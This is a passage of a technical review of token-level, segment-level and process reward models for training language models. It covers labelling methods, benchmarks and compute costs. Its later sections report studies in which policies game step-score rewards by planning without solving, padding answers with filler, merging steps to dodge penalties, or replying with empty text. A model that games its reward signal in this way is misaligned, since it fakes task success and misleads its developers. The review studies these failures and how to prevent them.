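| Token | 27.8% | 1,940 | 60.9% | 2,105 |

In both studies the best unit lies between the token and the whole answer, but their results for sentences differ. This is partly because Yin and colleagues also split "sentences" at commas and colons, so many of them were clauses. They also varied the entropy threshold for segments. A threshold of 1.5, which gives shorter segments, did clearly worse than thresholds from 1.75 to 2.25, which by their account gave segments averaging about three to seven words.

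Answers were longest with sentence rewards in one study and with token rewards in the other, so how finely the reward divides the text doesn't determine length by itself. How each study combined and normalised its scores probably matters at least as much, as the failed corrections in Yin and colleagues' experiment suggest. For a new task, scoring meaningful phrases or sentences is a reasonable place to start, but the evidence doesn't support a fixed rule.

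### Evidence on over-optimisation

None of these experiments repeats the test by Gao and colleagues, who tracked an independent score as the policy moved away from its starting point. Most report the win rate of the finished policy, which shows whether training helped but not whether the reward would have remained reliable with more training.

Length-controlled win rates at least guard against the well-known exploit of writing longer answers, and they can reverse a result. When Yin and colleagues placed each segment's reward on a single token instead of sharing it among the segment's tokens, the win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 34.0% to 39.1%. On AlpacaEval, however, answers became 18% longer and the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.1% to 26.0%. Length control would still miss other habits that please a judge, such as a confident tone or a particular format.

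Qiu and colleagues tested their reward models with best-of-n sampling, and the sentence-level model did best at every setting. They stopped at 32 samples, a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats, compared with about 10 in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The test therefore covers only the early range, where even a weak reward model may still be improving the answers. *2D-DPO* reports a smaller KL divergence than plain DPO throughout training, but without a quality measure at each point, this shows only that the policy moved less.

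*Redistributing Token-Level Rewards from Sequence-Level Feedback* comes closest to a proper test. It plots reward, KL divergence and GPT-4's judgments for policies trained to answer questions. Win rates generally rose with reward and showed no decline in the range tested. Twenty human participants also preferred answers from the policy trained with redistributed rewards, choosing them 42.0% of the time, against 23.5% for ordinary PPO. However, KL rose steeply early on with redistribution. The policy may have scored higher partly because it had moved further from its starting point, and the plots don't compare the two methods at equal KL.

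The final results in *RED* are less reassuring. The next table shows the average reward for PPO with a single score and with redistribution. The margin is the percentage of cases in which GPT-4 preferred the trained policy minus the percentage in which it preferred the starting model.

| Task and model | Reward: single | Reward: redistributed | Margin: single | Margin: redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
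| Questions, LLaMA | 1.455 | 3.475 | 2.0 | 39.0 |
| Questions, LLaMA 3 | 3.965 | 5.625 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Questions, Qwen2.5 | 4.155 | 4.504 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA | 0.218 | 0.222 | 15.0 | 33.0 |
| Summaries, LLaMA 3 | 1.883 | 1.986 | 59.5 | 57.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 | 0.623 | 1.668 | 31.0 | 44.0 |

Redistribution raised the reward in all six cases, but GPT-4's margin rose in four and fell in two. For LLaMA 3 on questions, a large gain in reward brought almost no gain in GPT-4's margin. Over-optimisation would produce this pattern, but so would a judge too noisy to detect a small improvement. The percentages come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 prompts per test. With that many prompts, the difference between two margins has a standard error of roughly eight points. Using GPT-4 to score checkpoints from the same runs at matched KL could distinguish these explanations.

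## Building a process reward model and what it costs

A worked maths solution is easier to score in parts than an essay, because it usually comes in steps that people can check individually. A process reward model scores each of those steps. Building the model requires deciding what makes a step good and getting labels for a great many steps.

### Correct steps and promising steps

Some process reward models predict whether a step is correct, while others predict how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that point. To illustrate the difference, suppose a policy works in a roundabout way through the rice question, in which a recipe for four uses 300 g and ten people are coming. The table gives a checker's verdict on each step and the number of fresh continuations, out of eight, that reach the correct answer of 750 g. The counts are invented.

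| Step | Correct? | Continuations that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ten people are six more than four. | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| 2. Six people need 300 × 6 ÷ 4 = 400 g. | No, 450 g | 1 of 8 |
| 3. In total that is 300 + 450 = 750 g. | Yes, taken alone | 8 of 8 |

Step 1 is true, but it starts an indirect approach on which this policy often makes mistakes. Step 2 is wrong, though one continuation corrects the error and still reaches the right answer. Step 3 switches to the right figure without acknowledging the error. A reward model that scores correctness should mark step 2 as wrong, while one that scores the chance of reaching the right answer gives step 3 its highest score.

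Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, argue that a model is only a process reward model if it predicts whether each step is correct. They call a model that predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed a value model, since it estimates the same thing as PPO's value function. Its target also depends on which policy continues the solution. A stronger policy would recover more often from the error in step 2, 300 × 6 ÷ 4 = 400, but the step would still be incorrect.

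The chance of success is the natural target for credit assignment, as in the resampling experiments of Kazemnejad and colleagues, while correctness is the natural target for finding mistakes that a reader would care about. Papers also define correctness differently. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, labelled a step correct only if every step up to that point was correct, so step 3 would be labelled incorrect. The labelling rubric in *VersaPRM* (2025) instead allows a good step to repair an earlier mistake.

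### Labels from people

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built the best-known set of human step labels, PRM800K. They first trained a generator based on GPT-4 to write each step on its own line. Labellers then read its solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. They saw the final answer but no reference solution, since seeing one might have biased them towards one method.

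Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and moved the solution forward. A step that met every condition except progress was neutral, and anything else was negative. In the main phase, they stopped at the first negative step. The training set has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, or roughly eleven per solution. Before the main phase, each labeller had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions.

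A reward model learns little from solutions with obvious mistakes, so Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that reached a wrong answer but scored highly under the current reward model. They retrained that model between rounds of labelling. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions in a similar way was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as choosing them at random.

The finished model reads a solution once and predicts a label after each step. Multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct gives a score for the whole solution. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If one of them drops to 0.1, the score falls to 0.08, so a single clear mistake is enough to give the whole solution a low score.

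### Labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd* (2023), researchers from DeepSeek and several universities replaced the labellers with a check of the final answer. A language model called the completer continues the solution $N$ times from the end of each step. If $a_j$ is the answer that continuation $j$ reaches and $a^*$ is the right one, the step gets one of two labels:

$$y^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*], \qquad y^{\text{hard}} = \max_j\, \mathbb{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

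The soft label is the success rate, and the hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds. The rice solution gets soft labels of 0.625, 0.125 and 1, but its hard labels are all 1, so they don't show the mistake in step 2.

With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, hard labels agreed with human ones on 86% of 160 steps from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Taking more continuations lowered the accuracy. Suppose the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time. The chance that at least one of $N$ continuations succeeds, so that the step is wrongly labelled correct, is $1 - 0.9^N$, which rises from 34% for four continuations to 57% for eight and 97% for 32. Soft labels avoid this error, but a correct step in a hard problem may also have a 10% success rate, in which case more sampling can't distinguish it from the wrong step.

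The labels also take a lot of computation. A solution with ten steps and eight continuations from each requires 80 extra generations. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so if all the steps are equally long, the extra text is as long as 36 full solutions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that collecting data and training a model by this method took 38.8 times as much computation as training on outcomes alone. Developers do this sampling when they build the training set, and the finished model scores new solutions without it.

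Formal tools can sometimes label steps without any continuations. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses Z3, a program that checks logical arguments, to test individual steps. The labels then don't depend on whether a completer happens to reach the right answer, but the method works only for steps that translate into formal logic.

### Step rewards from outcomes alone

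Yuan and colleagues avoid step labels altogether by giving the reward model, a language model $\pi_\phi$, the form of DPO's implicit reward. Training needs only a right-or-wrong label for each response, and the score splits into token rewards:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t, \qquad r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Suppose the reference model gives "400" a probability of 0.2 in step 2 of the rice solution, and training on outcomes lowers this to 0.05. With $\beta = 0.05$, the token's reward is $0.05 \times \log 0.25$, or about −0.07.

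The running total of these rewards has a useful meaning:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

Averaging the ratio $\pi_\phi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over everything that the reference model might write next gives the ratio for the text so far, because the reference probabilities of the continuations cancel and those of $\pi_\phi$ add up to one. The running total is therefore a kind of average of the scores that the finished response might get, weighted towards the high ones. It can be computed without sampling, and it lies between the plain average, which soft labels estimate, and the maximum, which hard labels estimate.

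However, the identity holds for any language model in place of $\pi_\phi$, including a badly trained one. It averages the reward model's scores rather than the true chance of success. If the reward model has learned to favour a habit that often accompanies right answers, it will give higher scores to the tokens that express that habit.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by using it to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three generators. The best version averaged 50.4% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 47.8% for their own implementation of *Math-Shepherd* on the same data. The worst version averaged 45.7%, so the choice of loss matters. A second round of training on *Math-Shepherd* labels left the best version's average almost unchanged, at 50.1%, though those labels were noisy. Scoring takes longer than with an ordinary reward model because two models must process each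 response. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, generating and scoring together took 2.4 times as long as generation alone, compared with 1.7 times for an ordinary reward model.

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, turned this into a training method called PRIME. The policy and the reward model start as copies of the same model. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, and a rule-based program checks the answers or runs tests. The reward model learns from those outcomes, and the policy then trains on both the reward model's token rewards and the outcome reward. Because the labels come from the outcome check, the reward model can keep learning from the policy's latest responses without anyone labelling steps.

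After 240 training steps, a 7-billion-parameter policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained with outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps. Each step took 680 seconds instead of 531, so it needed about half the time overall. Continually updating the reward model was important. When Cui and colleagues instead froze one they had trained beforehand on 500,000 extra responses, it became steadily worse at telling right responses from wrong ones.

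### Early comparisons of process and outcome labels

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison, using GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. They counted both wrong final answers and trace errors, which are solutions with a right answer but at least one wrong step. In one such solution, a policy wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but still got the right number of face masks.

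The first comparison was between two policies trained without a reward model. One imitated full human-written solutions, and the other learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. Their final answers were wrong about equally often (22.3% and 23.5%), but the trace error rate was 11.4% for the first policy and 19.8% for the second.

They then trained reward models to choose among 96 solutions from the imitating policy. An outcome reward model learned to predict whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model also learned from 9,856 human step labels on 1,560 solutions. The process model did slightly better than the outcome model on both wrong final answers (14.1% against 14.8%) and trace errors (3.5% against 4.4%). The trace error estimates came from 200 solutions per method and depended heavily on how strict the raters were, so the difference in trace error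 means little.

One reason for the small gap is that the outcome model had partly learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels only 77%. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a valid step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to maths, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

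Lightman and colleagues found a much larger difference on the harder MATH problems. Their process reward model chose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem and picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat their outcome reward model at every number of solutions, and its lead grew as that number increased. On 234 questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions each, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

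These two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which only the labels differed. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers, much as Gao and colleagues used a gold model. They trained one set of small reward models on its labels for where the first mistake was, and another on its labels for whether a solution contained any mistake. They trained a third set on checks of the final answer. Labels that located the mistake worked best at every dataset size, and final-answer checks worked worst. Because only the labels differed, this is good evidence that finer labels can make a reward model more accurate. Lightman and colleagues attribute the smaller gap that DeepMind found to its small number of step labels.

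Both studies used step scores mainly to choose among finished solutions. The large process reward model showed no sign of over-optimisation up to 1,860 samples, or about 6.5 nats by the KL formula, but step scores don't guarantee this result. In *Math-Shepherd*, accuracy rose with the number of samples when the reward models had 70 billion parameters but declined when they had 7 billion, even though the test stopped at 256 samples, or about 4.5 nats.

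### Problems with sampled labels and best-of-n tests

Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team began with the *Math-Shepherd* recipe and got disappointing results. To find out why, they trained process reward models on labels from different sources. They used each model to choose among eight solutions and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracies on flawed and correct solutions.

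| Source of labels | Samples | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Continuations, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

Models trained on human labels were the best at locating mistakes, even with the least data. Judge labels, which came from a 72-billion-parameter language model, beat sampled labels when both were applied to the same solutions. The gap was widest on hard problems, where a completer often fails even when it starts from a correct step. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, the model trained on Qwen's sampled labels located 12% of the mistakes and accepted 54% of the correct solutions. The model trained on human labels located 30% and accepted 86%.

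The best-of-8 results put the last three rows in the opposite order, though the differences are small. None of the four models beat taking the most common answer, which scored 66.2%. The reversed order helps explain why *Math-Shepherd*, which used the same kind of test, reported that its labels were better than PRM800K's.

Best-of-n counts any right answer as correct, including the one in the flawed rice solution. A process reward model gains nothing by correctly rejecting that solution and may lose a point by picking another. The Qwen team's annotators found wrong steps in many solutions with right answers, especially on harder problems. The other publicly available process reward models the team tested caught fewer than half of these cases. Several also gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of responses, which suggests that their scores depended mainly on the answer.

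The way to combine step scores depends on what they predict. Multiplying them makes sense if each score is the probability that its step is correct. But if each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, a correct solution to a hard problem could score 0.5 on each of its first nine steps and 1 on the tenth, giving a product of only 0.002. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked better than multiplying for models trained on sampled labels.

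To fix this, they kept only solutions for which the judge and the sampled continuations agreed on where the first mistake was. This discarded about 60% of the data, but the resulting model located mistakes about as well as one trained on all the judge labels. The step labels made their final 72-billion-parameter process reward model far better at finding mistakes than an outcome reward model of the same size. It scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 38.9 for the outcome model. It was hardly any better at picking right answers, scoring 69.3% in the best-of-8 test compared with the outcome model's 68.9%.

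### Reasoning before scoring

The process reward models above output a label or a number directly after each step. A generative process reward model first writes out a check of the step, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes as thinking and then judging. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains both kinds, one that gives a list of step verdicts and one that writes a rationale before each verdict.

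ProcessBench gave early evidence that reasoning helps models judge solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model, scored 87.9 as a judge, well above the Qwen team's specialised 72-billion-parameter model. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview scored 71.5, while the larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 61.2. These models differ in other ways too, but reasoning may help because a reward model that outputs a score directly cannot redo a calculation.

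A capable general model may need no step labels. *PRISM* (2026) prompts a language model to mark each step +1, 0 or −1 with a short note, and a program reads only the marks. The prompt requires −1 for anything missing or unverifiable, so a correct solution that skips obvious steps could score badly. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a general model to score several candidate actions at each step of an agent's task. On TauBench, a test of agents that use tools, choosing among nine candidates instead of taking a single one raised the success rate by 7 points, to 55.7%. On Terminal-Bench, a similar test, the gain was 4.5 points, to 54.3%.

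Reasoning also makes whole-response verdicts more competitive. The verifier in *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reads an entire proof eight times and accepts it only if it judges the proof correct every time. It achieved an F1 of 82.1, substantially better than GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" setting. If the readings were independent and each had a 30% chance of catching a subtle flaw, eight would catch it 94% of the time. However, a 2% false-alarm rate per reading would lead the verifier to reject 15% of correct proofs.

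### Outside mathematics

Process reward models have had trouble with subjects missing from their training data. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared process and outcome reward models, with step labels only for maths. The process models were better on MATH at every model size, but on science questions and coding, which type was better depended on the size.

More recent work builds process reward models for particular fields. *BioPRM* (2026) checks the steps of biology protocols. Its average precision, which measures how well it ranks wrong steps above correct ones, was 84.2%, compared with 35.1% for *VersaPRM*, which was trained on synthetic reasoning in several fields. The benchmark was built for *BioPRM*'s task, which gave it an advantage. On whole protocols, *BioPRM* scored only slightly higher than an outcome reward model (93.5% against 91.8%), so here too the step labels mainly helped to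 locate mistakes.

The requirements for a step also differ in other fields. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a generative process reward model for systems that retrieve documents, where a step must be logical and the retrieved passages must support it. In *SCI-PRM* (2026), a step of scientific reasoning includes any tool call and its output, so the score can reflect how the policy used the tool.

Dividing a response into steps is also difficult, which is one reason DeepSeek's researchers gave for avoiding process rewards. The Qwen team split solutions at blank lines, which works only if the policy puts one idea in each paragraph. Long reasoning also includes attempts the policy later abandons. Cui and colleagues point out that a wrong step can help by ruling out an approach, so penalising every mistake could discourage useful exploration.

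### Process rewards beside the alternatives

The table compares process reward models with segment rewards and with rewards that a language model generates for each whole response.

| Reward | Labels needed | Domains covered | Clear steps needed? | Cost of scoring a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment reward | Preferences between whole answers, or marks on their parts | Open-ended answers, summaries | No, punctuation or entropy can set the cuts | One reading |
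| Process reward, human labels | A verdict on each step up to the first mistake | Mainly maths | Yes | One reading |
| Process reward, sampled labels | A known final answer and about 80 continuations per ten-step solution | Problems with checkable answers | Yes | One reading |
| Implicit process reward | Right or wrong for each response | Maths, coding | No, it scores tokens | Two readings, one by each model |
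| Reasoning process reward | None if prompted, otherwise usually step verdicts | Maths, document search | Yes | A written check of each step |
| Generated reward for the whole response | None if prompted, otherwise verdicts or preferences | Anything the judge can assess | No | One written judgement |

Reward models trained on the least expensive labels don't always need the least compute to score a response. A language model can read the tokens of a finished response in parallel, but it must write its own judgement one token at a time. For a ten-step solution of 500 tokens, an ordinary process reward model reads those 500 tokens once. A reasoning model that writes 100 tokens to judge each step writes 1,000 in total, twice as many as the policy wrote to produce the solution.

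During reinforcement learning, the process reward model has to score every response, which can take considerable compute even without written checks. *PRPO* (2026) ran a 7-billion-parameter process reward model on eight H200 data-centre GPUs to train a policy with 1.5 billion parameters. With written checks, a run with about 5.3 million responses, as many as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, would require 53 million checks at ten steps per response, and long reasoning has many more steps than that.

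Low-cost scores don't help if the policy learns to exploit them. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a run in which a policy trained on the sum of its step scores learned to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) therefore argues for judging process reward models by the policies trained with them, which neither ProcessBench nor best-of-n does.

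## Training on step scores without inviting reward hacking

A process reward model scores each step of a response. Best-of-n uses these scores only to compare finished answers, but reinforcement learning trains the policy to write answers that score well. The rule for turning step scores into a training signal therefore influences which answers the policy learns to write, even when every score is reasonable.

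### Four answers to one question

Suppose a process reward model scores four answers to the question of how much rice ten people need, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correct answer reaches 750 g in three steps. The flawed answer has an error in its third step and arrives at 700 g. The filler answer consists of six true remarks, such as "Rice is a grain", and gives no quantity. The empty answer is a single sentence, "Let's work out how much rice is needed." The filler and empty answers contain no mistakes, so a model that checks for mistakes will find few problems in them.

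| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum | Check for 750 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: flawed | 0.9, 0.9, −0.8 | 1.0 | 0.33 | −0.8 | 0 |
| B: filler | 0.5 six times | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C: correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1 |
| D: empty | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

The sum ranks the filler answer first because every harmless remark adds another 0.5. The minimum ranks the correct answer above the filler answer, but the minimum and the average both rank the empty answer above those two, because its one safe step has no weaker step beside it to lower its score.

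Reinforcement learning normally sums rewards, so the return of an action is the total reward from that point on. The process-supervised version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* subtracts the group's average step score before summing, which ranks the correct answer first here. But it still rewards length when steps score above the average. If the filler remarks scored 0.8 each, the filler answer would come first again.

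### Taking the minimum

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) proposed training on the minimum in *Stop Summation* and called their method PURE. They noticed a mismatch: researchers often choose among finished solutions by the lowest step score, but then train policies on the sum. If step $w$ has the lowest score in a response, PURE's return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} r_w & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

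Steps up to and including the worst one get its score because they led to it. Later steps get zero because they don't affect the minimum. For example, if a three-step solution has a mistake in the middle and scores 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9, its returns are −0.8, −0.8 and 0. Summing the scores would instead give returns of 1.0, 0.1 and 0.9, so without a baseline, training would reinforce even the wrong step. Using the minimum also keeps returns within the range of a single step score, however many steps the solution has.

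To implement this, PURE reweights the scores and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The temperature $T$ controls how much of the weight goes to the lowest score. At the paper's setting of 0.1, the flawed answer's scores become almost exactly 0, 0 and −0.8. The correct answer's scores become 0.08, 0.20 and 0.47, which add up to about 0.74, close to its lowest original score of 0.7.

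Cheng and colleagues trained a process reward model on PRM800K, then trained three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. The first policy learned only from its step scores, the second only from checks of the final answer, and the third from step scores on every problem plus answer checks on a random tenth of them. The table shows average accuracy on five maths benchmarks.

| Starting model | Answer checks only | Step scores only | Step scores and 10% answer checks |
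|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 45.6% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 48.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 40.6% | 40.3% | 43.3% |

The paper prints 49.3% for step scores alone on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the five results beside that figure average 48.3%.

These results come from training on the minimum step score. Training on the sum of step scores collapsed at training step 25, with or without answer checks, and by step 80 the policy averaged about 30%, below its starting score of 39.5%. With the minimum, both versions that used step scores reached the MATH-500 accuracy of answer checks alone in about 30% as many training steps. Finer rewards therefore sped up learning as measured in training steps, but that measure leaves out the compute needed to run the process reward model.

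The equal final accuracy needs more caution, because the table reports the best checkpoint from each run. With step scores alone, the policy began to exploit the reward at training step 270, and the share of correct answers fell sharply while the process reward kept rising. A developer without reference answers to check against wouldn't have known when to stop training.

Most of the lead of the best model, at 53.3%, comes from AMC 2023, where it scored 82.5% and the other two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 60.0%, a difference of nine questions out of 40. On the remaining four benchmarks, the three versions' averages were within 0.7 points. For the other two starting models, adding answer checks raised the average on those four benchmarks by about 2.5 points over step scores alone. A few checks therefore probably help, but by less than the headline result suggests.

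### Three kinds of reward hacking

Cheng and colleagues observed three kinds of reward hacking, each with its own cause.

The first form of reward hacking was planning without solving. Given a trigonometry problem, a policy wrote seven steps describing which identities to apply but never substituted a number. The process reward model scored planning steps higher than attempts at calculation, and summing the step scores widened the gap. Using the minimum step score instead prevented this.

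The second was putting the whole solution into one step, which resulted from a poorly chosen baseline. An early version subtracted the other responses' average reward per step once for every step. If that average is 0.2, a three-step response with a total process reward of 0.7 keeps 0.1, while a one-step response with the same total keeps 0.5. The process reward model used blank lines to separate steps, so the policy learned to leave them out. One such response calculated the median of a triangle as √545, about 23.3, instead of 30, and no blank line separated the mistake from the rest. Subtracting the same amount regardless of the number of steps fixed the problem.

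The last was writing no solution. The policy replied with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or an empty response. Taking the minimum doesn't rule out these replies, just as it doesn't rule out the empty answer to the rice question. The process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for an opening line can't depend on whether a solution follows. Cheng and colleagues consider this outcome inevitable when such a model supplies the only reward. Adding answer checks prevented it in their runs. They suggest that a generative process reward model might also help, but did not test one.

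### Step scores as the only reward

In *Reward Under Attack* (March 2026), Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues used GRPO to train a weak policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 problems using step scores alone, with no reward for correct answers. In one run, the reward was the last step's score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model, which predicts the chance of success. In the other, it was the lowest step score from the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter model, which is designed to detect the first mistake.

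With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy wrote elaborate but faulty solutions. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's answers to AIME 2025 problems, without changing the mathematics, to find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style. The average reward was 0.246 for the untrained policy, 0.641 for the trained one and 0.472 after rewording. Rewording therefore removed 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). Some of that drop could come from the rewording itself, but rewording ordinary solutions hardly changed the scores from a larger Skywork model. The other 57% isn't evidence of better reasoning, because rewording preserves the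 number of steps and the overall plan, and the reward model may favour those whether or not the solution is right.

The experiment's design made exploitation likely, because a policy that can hardly solve any of its training problems can earn reward more easily by changing its style than by solving them. An outcome reward alone would not have taught it much either, because at a 3% success rate, 78% of groups of eight responses contain no correct answer. The experiment therefore shows that these reward models can be exploited under ordinary training, but not how often this happens when a policy can improve by solving more problems.

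This helps reconcile it with PURE, whose policies already solved between 61% and 72% of MATH-500 before training and so could raise their step scores for a while by solving more problems. In both studies, though, policies trained on the minimum step score with no answer check eventually wrote responses with no solution, after 270 steps in PURE and within 100 in the other study.

Easier problems don't seem to be enough to prevent reward hacking. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the same Qwen reward model, but on MATH, where the untrained policy got at least one correct answer to about 54% of the problems. With the product of the step scores as the only reward, the policy reached 14.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 39.8% with outcome rewards. This time the wrong answers with high rewards tended to be long and highly structured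 instead of empty.

The choice of reward model also mattered. When Agrawal and colleagues substituted *Math-Shepherd*, accuracy was 36.2%, even though that model is much worse at locating mistakes. This may be because it predicts the chance of success, so a harmless opening line doesn't automatically get a high score. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, also fared better when trained with the Qwen reward model, scoring 61.0%, close to the 61.7% for outcome rewards. However, Agrawal and colleagues trained the larger policy with LoRA, which updates only small matrices added to the network, so it may have changed too little to exploit the reward.

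### Adding a check of the final answer

Several methods from 2026 combine step scores with an outcome reward. The simplest approach, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, describe as one of their baselines, is a weighted average:

$$R = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{1}[\text{answer correct}]$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the correct rice answer gets 0.90, the empty one 0.48, the filler 0.25 and the flawed one 0.17. But if the policy never samples the correct answer, the empty answer gets the highest reward in the group. Step scores are needed most on hard problems, but a weighted average is least reliable there because the policy is less likely to sample a correct answer.

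A fixed process-reward weight can also cause trouble later in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent that learned to edit videos. After update 30, its process reward kept rising while its outcome reward fell, because it continued gathering evidence with its tools and often stopped before producing a result. Reducing the process weight to zero over the course of training mitigated this. The agent then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, about the same as the 0.559 it achieved with outcome rewards alone. On a fourth type, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone.

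#### Step scores only for correct answers

Another approach is to multiply the process score by the outcome, so that wrong answers get nothing. *HaPRL* (2026) uses this gate for agents that search images, and *StructReward* (2026) uses a similar one for reasoning about images and text. *H$^2$R* (2026) compares strict, softer and no gating on maths problems. When only correct answers could earn process rewards, accuracy was 45.65%, and 0% of wrong answers were counted as reward hacking. These figures were 41.30% and 18.7% with a softer gate, and 39.13% and 34.2% with none. The accuracies match 21, 19 and 18 correct answers out of 46, which suggests a test of 46 problems, so the strict gate's lead may be only two or three problems.

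A strict gate removes the reward for filler and empty answers, but it also loses much of the benefit of step scores, because the policy still learns nothing from a group of wrong answers. The step scores can only rank correct answers, for instance by favouring a well-supported answer over a lucky guess.

#### Step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* does the reverse. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training uses the outcome reward alone. If all the answers are wrong, each step gets the sum of its own score and all later ones, normalised across the group. The table compares versions of this method for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy.

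| Training signal | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 39.8% | 24.8% |
| Product of step scores, always | 14.2% | 10.0% |
| Credit for each step, always | 34.0% | 21.7% |
| Product of step scores, only if all are wrong | 39.6% | 26.7% |
| Credit for each step, only if all are wrong | 41.6% | 27.8% |

Giving each step its own credit reduced the damage from step scores, but accuracy rose above that of outcome-only training only when the gate was used. The full method gained three percentage points on average, two of them from AMC problems. The paper reports a gain of about 20% because it averages relative gains, which counts a rise from 15.1% to 27.7% on AMC as 84%.

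*VeriGate* sums step scores, even though summation made PURE's training collapse. In a group containing only the flawed, filler and empty rice answers, its rule gives the first filler step an advantage of +1.7 and the empty answer −0.2, so training reinforces filler. The protection comes from groups that include a correct answer, where the filler ranks below it. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum doesn't change the advantages. But the proof doesn't cover a habit that raises every step score by 0.1, because that adds 0.6 to the first sum of a six-step answer and only 0.1 to that of a one-step answer.

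The gate also offers less protection as problems get harder. Before training, all sampled answers were wrong for 46% of problems in MATH and 83% in the harder DAPO-MATH. The process reward model would therefore have more influence on DAPO-MATH, where its scores also agreed less with correctness.

A second process reward model can help detect exploitation when correct answers are too rare to compare policies by accuracy. On problems that the policy had failed to solve after initial training, the policy trained on the product of step scores averaged 0.508 under the Qwen model but 0.033 under *Math-Shepherd*. The policy trained with *VeriGate* averaged 0.201 and 0.142, respectively. Both policies solved fewer than 2% of the problems, so they barely differed in accuracy.

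#### Comparing wrong answers with one another

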